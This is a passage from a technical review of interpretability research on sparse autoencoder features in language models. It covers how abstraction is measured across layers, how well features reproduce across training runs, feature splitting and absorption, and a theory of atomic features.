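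To check whether nonlocality is a stable property of a feature, the team measured 2,000 features per layer on encyclopedia articles, school maths problems and Python code. In Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlations between these collections were 0.85–0.92 in layer 5 and 0.71–0.73 in layer 20. In Llama-3-8B, they averaged only 0.40–0.61, depending on the layer. Correcting for noise from averaging over a limited number of passages raised the Llama figures only to 0.53–0.67, so a feature's rank in Llama depends considerably on the kind of text.

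In models from three families, the average nonlocality of features rises from the first layers to about the middle of the network, then levels off. The nonlocality of the layer's whole activation vector broadly follows the same curve. Part of the rise must therefore come from the network itself, because every attention layer can bring in information from more tokens. The rise does not necessarily mean that the features become more abstract.

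Lin and colleagues reran the token-insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason, and got almost the same class sizes as Ma and colleagues. The inserted tokens tended to have less effect on features with higher nonlocality, with correlations of −0.39 to −0.46 across four layers. In pairs of one token-driven and one context-dependent feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time.

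One paraphrase test scored each feature by taking the share of its activation that remains after rewording a passage and subtracting the share that remains after shuffling the passage's words. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on a passage, 6 on a paraphrase, 2 on the shuffled passage and 0 on an unrelated text. It keeps 60% of its activation after rewording and 20% after shuffling, so its score is 0.4. A negative score would mean that the feature depends more on the individual words than on their combined meaning. Across 96 features, the correlation between this score and nonlocality was 0.27, which is statistically significant but weak.

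These results support using nonlocality to compare groups of features, but the groups overlap too heavily to provide a cut-off for a single feature. In layer 19, the token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits and the context-dependent ones 4.68. So even the token-driven features, which a few inserted tokens were enough to activate, were sensitive to a good deal of context.

Lin and colleagues call the measure correlational and note that other formulas for the shares or the entropy would also be reasonable. Wide influence also does not guarantee abstract content. A feature that detects whether a word has already occurred in the text would depend on a long passage but respond only to form. When Lin and colleagues audited features that researchers had selected to make a model safer, they found that most tracked a token's position in the text rather than its content.

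### Counting abstract parts in a description

Another way to estimate a feature's level of abstraction is from its description, provided that the description has a fixed structure. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small formal language for this purpose. It resembles regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, but some of its parts refer to meaning:

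| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Matches an exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Matches any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Matches any word for a kind of thing | "red", "blue" |
| Context | Limits a pattern to one kind of text | In political text, "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

The parts of a description can follow one another or be alternatives. For example, a feature that fires on "expected to" and "expects to" is described as the lexeme "expect" followed by the symbol "to". This is close to the formal notation that Huang and colleagues had suggested to make descriptions less vague.

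In tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o-mini's descriptions in this language were about as accurate as those in ordinary English, and more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same GPT-2 feature again from different examples, it produced an identical description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary English.

Boggust and colleagues then described 1,000 features from every layer. In later layers, the descriptions had more parts on average, fewer had only one part, and the share of fields rose while the share of lexemes fell. They conclude that features become more complex and abstract with depth.

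The number of parts in a feature's description is the weaker half of this evidence, because a polysemantic feature also needs a long description. One feature had to be described as "clothing or Ernest", and the descriptions of others were long lists of unrelated symbols. A layer with many polysemantic features would therefore look complex without being abstract.

The share of fields avoids this problem, but a feature that counts as abstract in this language can count as token-driven in an insertion test. For example, a feature could match the field "days of the week" by responding to the seven day names wherever they occur. The language also doesn't specify some details, such as whether "fruit" covers "Fruit", and GPT-4o-mini was not always consistent about them.

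### A census of surface and conceptual features

Wang and colleagues estimated how common high-level features are in a whole dictionary. They compared ordinary SAEs, which encode one token's vector at a time, with chunk-level SAEs, which encode the average vector of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. A single word has little effect on the average of a long passage, so chunk-level SAEs should be less likely to form features for particular words.

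All the SAEs had 65,536 features and used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each one. For every feature, a language model read ten passages from different documents that strongly activate it, without knowing which SAE the feature came from or how strong the activations were. It then chose one of three levels:

- **Level 0:** no reusable rule covers at least six of the passages.
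- **Level 1:** a surface rule alone explains at least eight. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and the spelling of programming terms.
- **Level 2:** a coherent concept is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passed if it reached level 2 and no surface rule was sufficient by itself. In the standard SAE, 17.2% of features passed, compared with 34.8% in a chunk-level SAE trained to reproduce the average vector.

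The remaining 82.8% of the standard SAE's features include both surface features and features for which the judge found no rule. The census covers only one layer of one model, relies on a language model's judgment, and has the usual weakness of methods based on top examples.

The researchers also directly tested features for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, they chose the best feature from each SAE and set a cut-off that its activation rarely exceeded on ordinary text. They then had a language model write two versions of 100 passages, one that kept the reasoning without its typical words and one that kept the words without the reasoning. For backtracking, the feature from the chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the passages without the typical words, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

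The comparison put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because some of the removed words had activated their features. Even so, it limits what can be concluded from the failure of all 248 features in the earlier study. If one feature can detect most cases of backtracking without the usual words, the layer contains information about backtracking beyond those words. The token-level SAEs may not have captured it in a single feature.

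### Meaning that survives translation

Translation is a stronger test of invariance than paraphrase because it replaces almost every token. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, again used Serbian's two alphabets, this time with 300 sentences plus English and Russian versions. For each sentence, Karne recorded which SAE features were active in Gemma-3-27B at the last token. The overlap between two sentences is the IoU of their sets of active features:

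| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

If each text activates 15 features, an overlap of 0.39 means that the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share about eight of them, while unrelated sentences share three or four. Many of the SAE features active at the end of a sentence therefore depend on its content. This is compatible with the results on reasoning features, because Karne measured average overlap, while Ma and colleagues searched for any paraphrase that would switch a feature off.

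Karne then tested individual descriptions, using features that fired on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose published descriptions named a topic or meaning. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. That ratio is probably too high, because choosing features that fired on English and Russian favored those languages. Within Serbian, the features also missed Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters, a smaller difference that the selection cannot explain. Karne suggests that features work best in the languages and scripts that the model saw most in training, a limit that is missing from their descriptions.

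### What the measures imply about depth

These methods give different results for how abstraction changes through a network. The table also includes Liu and Deng's weight-based criterion and Ma and colleagues' result on token concentration, which is the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its 30 most activating tokens.

| Measure | Model | Change from early to late layers |
|---|---|---|
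| Nonlocality (Lin and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B and others | Rises until about the middle, then stays level |
| Parts and fields in descriptions (Boggust and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B | Rise |
| Overlap between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase (Karne) | Gemma-3-27B | Peaks in the lower-middle layers, then falls |
| Token concentration (Ma and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4B | High, then low in the middle, then high |
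| Share of features with coherent top tokens (Liu and Deng) | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | High, then low in the middle, then high |

The measures broadly agree that features depend more on individual tokens in the early layers than in the middle ones. They disagree about the late layers, where nonlocality stays high and feature descriptions become more abstract, but features also become more language-specific and more concentrated on particular tokens. Differences between models cannot fully explain this disagreement, since three of the five measures were applied to Gemma-2-2B.

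The results are consistent if late features use a lot of context to choose a particular word. For example, a feature might fire when an English text about winter is about to use the word "cold". It would have high nonlocality, because it depends on the whole passage, and its description would need a context. But it would not fire on the Russian version, and its top tokens would all be forms of "cold". Whether such a feature is abstract depends on whether one considers its input or its output. The middle layers look most promising for features that represent content in any wording, which fits Tikhomirova and Wulff's finding that probes never did best on the last layer.

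### Semantic by one definition, superficial by another

Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic partly because its top tokens have similar spellings, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https", which they regard as variants of one concept. The census by Wang and colleagues lists exact tokens and the spelling of programming terms among its surface rules. A feature that fires on those three tokens would be semantic by Liu and Deng's definition but superficial in the census. It would probably also be token-driven and have a nonlocality near zero.

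Both classifications are reasonable because they use the word in different senses. Liu and Deng ask whether a feature's tokens belong together in a way people can recognise, which is close to the sense Browne and Swift prefer. The census test is whether the feature responds to content and not just to form.

The contrast between content and form combines two questions that can have different answers: whether a feature is tied to one wording, and whether it depends on context beyond a single token. One feature that Liu and Deng found in Gemma-2-9B promotes the word for "your" in English, Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. If it also fires on these words, it is not tied to one wording, but it needs only a single token as input. A feature that fires on the word "left" only in political text is tied to one word and depends on the surrounding context.

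| | Depends on particular words | Independent of wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs one token** | The name "Robert" | "Your" in several languages |
| **Needs wider context** | "Left" in political text | Backtracking, however worded |

Nonlocality and token insertion mainly distinguish the rows of this table, while paraphrase and translation distinguish the columns. This may be one reason nonlocality correlates only weakly with the paraphrase score.

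Percentages of "semantic" features from different studies are therefore not necessarily comparable. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-9B met Liu and Deng's criterion, and about a sixth of those in a standard SAE for Qwen3.5-9B met the census's criterion. The two methods might select few of the same features if applied to the same SAE.

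## Whether a network has one true set of features

Counting semantic features assumes that there is a definite set to count. Suppose a layer represents three shapes, each in three colours. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a small SAE could use six features, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one could use nine, such as "blue square". Both can reconstruct the layer, but the larger one needs only one active feature per input instead of two, which SAE training rewards. Only the smaller SAE would have a feature for "square". That label would be accurate, but it would describe how the SAE divides up the activations as much as it describes the network.

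Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature is a mixture of simpler ones).

### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights. If a network had one set of features and SAEs reliably found it, different starting weights would lead to the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine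 similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were still easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.10.

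For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature recurs. Each SAE had 16,384 features and kept only the 64 strongest active on any token. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Features look more stable here than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and required only the decoder directions to match.

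Stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones and mattered much more for reconstructing the layer and predicting the next token. Descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of descriptions of stable features. More training reduced the share of unstable features up to a point, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

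On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of its features could still score well. Stability therefore reflects a difference between trained and random networks that Heap and colleagues found average description scores miss. A stable feature probably reflects structure that the network learned.

The unstable features may also reflect real structure. If a layer places the months on a circle, one SAE might cover the circle with three features, for December to March, April to July, and August to November. Another might use February to May, June to September, and October to January. Each direction in one SAE is then 60° from the nearest in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features match. The label "winter" fits a feature in only one of the SAEs, even though both cover the same plane.

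Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the directions of unstable features in one SAE spanned much the same region as those in another. In artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, SAEs almost always recovered the other 80 but found matches for the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

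Stability also depends on the type of SAE. When an SAE was trained with a penalty on activations instead of a fixed number of active features, 81% of its features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But at a similar number of active features, it reproduced 83% of the layer's variation, compared with 89% for the SAE with a fixed number. Archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from mixtures of data points, had also seemed more stable across runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that those runs started from identical directions, so their agreement does not show that different starting points lead to the same features.

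Even two SAEs with identical directions can activate different features on the same input. If the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (3, 1) is 3 times the first plus 1 times the second, and also 2 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. In their experiments on Pythia 160M, the paired directions of two SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of features active on the same token had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.40.

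Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms cannot both be right. This holds if each SAE is supposed to list the variables the network computes with, but both can be right as summaries of the activations, like the six-feature and nine-feature descriptions of the coloured shapes.

### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. All three labels can be correct, so splitting is not necessarily a problem, but it leaves open which dictionary has the right level of detail.

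To find out what larger SAEs add, Leask and colleagues moved features from an SAE with 1,536 features into one with 768, both trained on GPT-2. The larger SAE had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

They then trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 features, to see whether those directions were mixtures of simpler ones. The direction for "Albert Einstein" split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that was shown a feature's parts picked the correct description of the feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific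 to Einstein.

A more troublesome change is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on some of its own examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for "short" fires instead. The direction of this separate feature includes a small component for "starts with S", and because the feature fires strongly, it supplies this information to the model. Removing that component eliminated the feature's large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

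This happens because training pushes the SAE to keep few features active. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the token "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions produces the same vector with an activation of only 1.41, so the SAE gets a smaller penalty if it combines them and switches off the general "starts with S" feature.

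Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only with another, the SAE's version of the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Someone who read only the top examples of the first Gemma feature would label it "starts with S" without noticing the exceptions.

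### The atomic theory

These results suggest that SAE features are partly arbitrary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose another explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*: a definite set of features exists, but most SAEs are too small or too restricted to recover all of it. Their starting assumption, or postulate, is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input x, the network's vector is exactly

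f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The a's are fixed directions of length 1, and the z's are their strengths, which cannot be negative. At most K of the M strengths are above zero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that no small group of them nearly cancels out, so that one can work out the strengths from the vector. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms.

Their first theorem says that this dictionary is the only efficient one. Suppose that every combination of K atoms occurs in the inputs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and reproduces every vector exactly then faces three limits:

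- It cannot describe every input with fewer than K features.
- If it has fewer than M features, it must use at least 2K of them on some input.
- If it has exactly M features and uses at most K per input, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

For example, if there were 100,000 atoms and no text used more than 50, a dictionary with 99,999 features would need at least 100 features for at least one text. A computer has checked the proofs of the theory's results. The theorem shows that there is a single efficient set of atoms if the postulate is true, but it does not show that atoms exist.

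Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who has to describe the view from a window using a small vocabulary. There is usually a tree beside a sidewalk, so the word "sidewalktree" would save effort. But a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one, and the person would have to learn just as many words as with "tree" and "sidewalk". In vectors, if "tree" is (1, 0) and "sidewalk" is (0, 1), then "sidewalktree" is (0.71, 0.71) and "nosidewalk" is (0, −1). A tree alone is 1.41 times "sidewalktree" plus 1 times "nosidewalk", which takes two active features instead of one.

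Real SAEs probably have far fewer features than there are atoms, and they reconstruct vectors only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active features and comes close to the smallest possible error. An SAE with m features then recovers every atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. As m grows, that combined frequency shrinks, so the SAE recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. A third theorem extends the result to simple hierarchies, such as one where "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is.

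### Three tests

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. It also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both sets of texts, and that large enough SAEs will contain both general features and their more specific versions. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from 90 million texts.

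**Size.** In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of features for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers matched features by their activations instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, only 2% of the number in the largest SAE, so this result provides little evidence about the other features in that SAE.

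The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on which two collections were compared. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, with a median of 1%. Similarity between the collections therefore does not fully explain why the SAEs agreed. However, one of the five was the full collection, so some pairs shared training texts.

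**Hierarchy.** For initial letters, places and biological species, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered both general and specific categories best on average. Some general features disappeared and then came back. The table shows how often the best Gemini feature for "starts with a" fired on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
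| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with "molecules", SAE features that mix several atoms. If an SAE has only one feature for pets, it mixes "pet", "dog" and "cat" into a feature that fires on all of them. If it has two, the best combination is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature fires on every pet. With three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Molecules could also explain some polysemantic features. One feature in an SAE with 4,096 features fired on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had separate features for these topics.

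But the larger SAEs could also use more features per text, up to 128 versus 32 for the smallest. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use up to 128 as well, the dip for "starts with a" disappeared. This suggests that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active features. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing an SAE's size or the number of active features was not enough to prevent absorption. The results do not directly conflict, though. Chanin and colleagues studied vectors for single tokens inside language models, and their Gemma dictionaries had at most about 65,000 features.

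### What the assumptions leave out

The experiments used embedding models, which limits the conclusions. An embedding model's vectors summarise finished texts, usually so that software can compare them. The vectors inside a language model also carry information that later layers use to choose the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing these internal vectors next. Since an embedding is the model's final output, the experiments also cannot show that a network uses atoms in its computation.

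The assumption that every combination of atoms occurs is doubtful for many concepts. In the example of the coloured shapes, "red" and "blue" never occur together. If all colours and shapes also have the same strength, the nine-feature dictionary describes every input with one feature instead of two. These inputs do not meet the first theorem's conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer "blue" and "square" over "blue square" in the kind of case that made researchers doubt SAEs. The recovery principle has a weaker requirement, that no atom is almost always accompanied by a particular other atom.

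When features form a hierarchy, even the theory leaves some ambiguity about their directions. Suppose "pet" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and a text about a dog contains both at strength 1, giving (1, 1). An SAE could instead use (−1, 1) as its "dog" direction and give "pet" a strength of 2, since 2 × (1, 0) + (−1, 1) is also (1, 1). Both versions of "dog" fire on the same texts, so they would get the same label, but adding the second to an activation vector would also reduce "pet". The third theorem therefore guarantees only that an SAE recovers when each feature fires, not its direction.

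The guarantee in the second theorem is also weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so quadrupling the dictionary would only double the number covered. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The simulations also suggest that the number of active features doesn't have to be exactly right, but nobody knows the right number for a real model.

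SAE runs agree much more closely on data that fit the postulate than on real activations. When Nelson and colleagues generated vectors from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions, their most capable SAE found almost the same active features in each run, with an IoU of 0.997. On Pythia 160M, the same kind of SAE reached only 0.375. They attribute the difference mainly to training difficulties. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't exact sums of a few fixed directions.

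### The strong feature hypothesis

The atomic theory makes a narrower claim than the strong feature hypothesis, which is that everything a network represents has its own direction and that each direction stands for a simple concept people can understand by itself. If both are true, a long enough list of features would fully describe the network. Some plans for making AI safe depend on such a list. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie.

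Simple concepts are hard to identify. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and "greyhound" seems just as simple. Making the dictionary of features larger does not settle which concept is more basic, because a large enough dictionary could have a separate feature for every training example and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

A network may also use variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output. For example, a network that repeats an operation might count the repetitions. The count could have a definite direction, but the examples that activate it most strongly might look unrelated. Researchers would understand it only by working out the procedure that uses it. Other features may play different roles in different computations, so no single label would fit them.

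Some of the knowledge in a system may not be stored as features. For example, a chess program can choose a move by searching through thousands of later positions. It stores the chosen move, but may have no value that represents why that move was chosen. It is unclear how much language models work this way, but if they do at all, even a complete list of their features would leave out part of what they do.

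Features can still be useful despite these objections. If a network treats all blue squares alike, a tester can use "blue square" as a category and check a few examples instead of every picture of one, even if the network computes colour and shape separately. Features can thus range from memorised examples to groups of similar cases to the actual variables of the computation, and a good description of when a feature fires is not enough to tell which of these it is.

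Tests of the new theory show that many general features remain alongside the specific ones in larger dictionaries, so these dictionaries do more than cut concepts into ever smaller pieces. This weakens the objection that any level of detail is as good as another. It does not affect the objections about counters and search, because a unique dictionary could still contain features that people cannot interpret, and the theory does not cover knowledge that has no direction.

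The evidence so far suggests that networks have a core of common features that do not depend on the seed, the dictionary size or the exact training text. A label for one of these features mainly describes the network. For rarer features, the label may depend on how one SAE divided a shared region. Researchers can check which kind a feature is by training a few more SAEs with other seeds and sizes and looking for the same feature. If it does not reappear, they can still study the region it belongs to, but they should not treat its label as the name of something the network represents separately.
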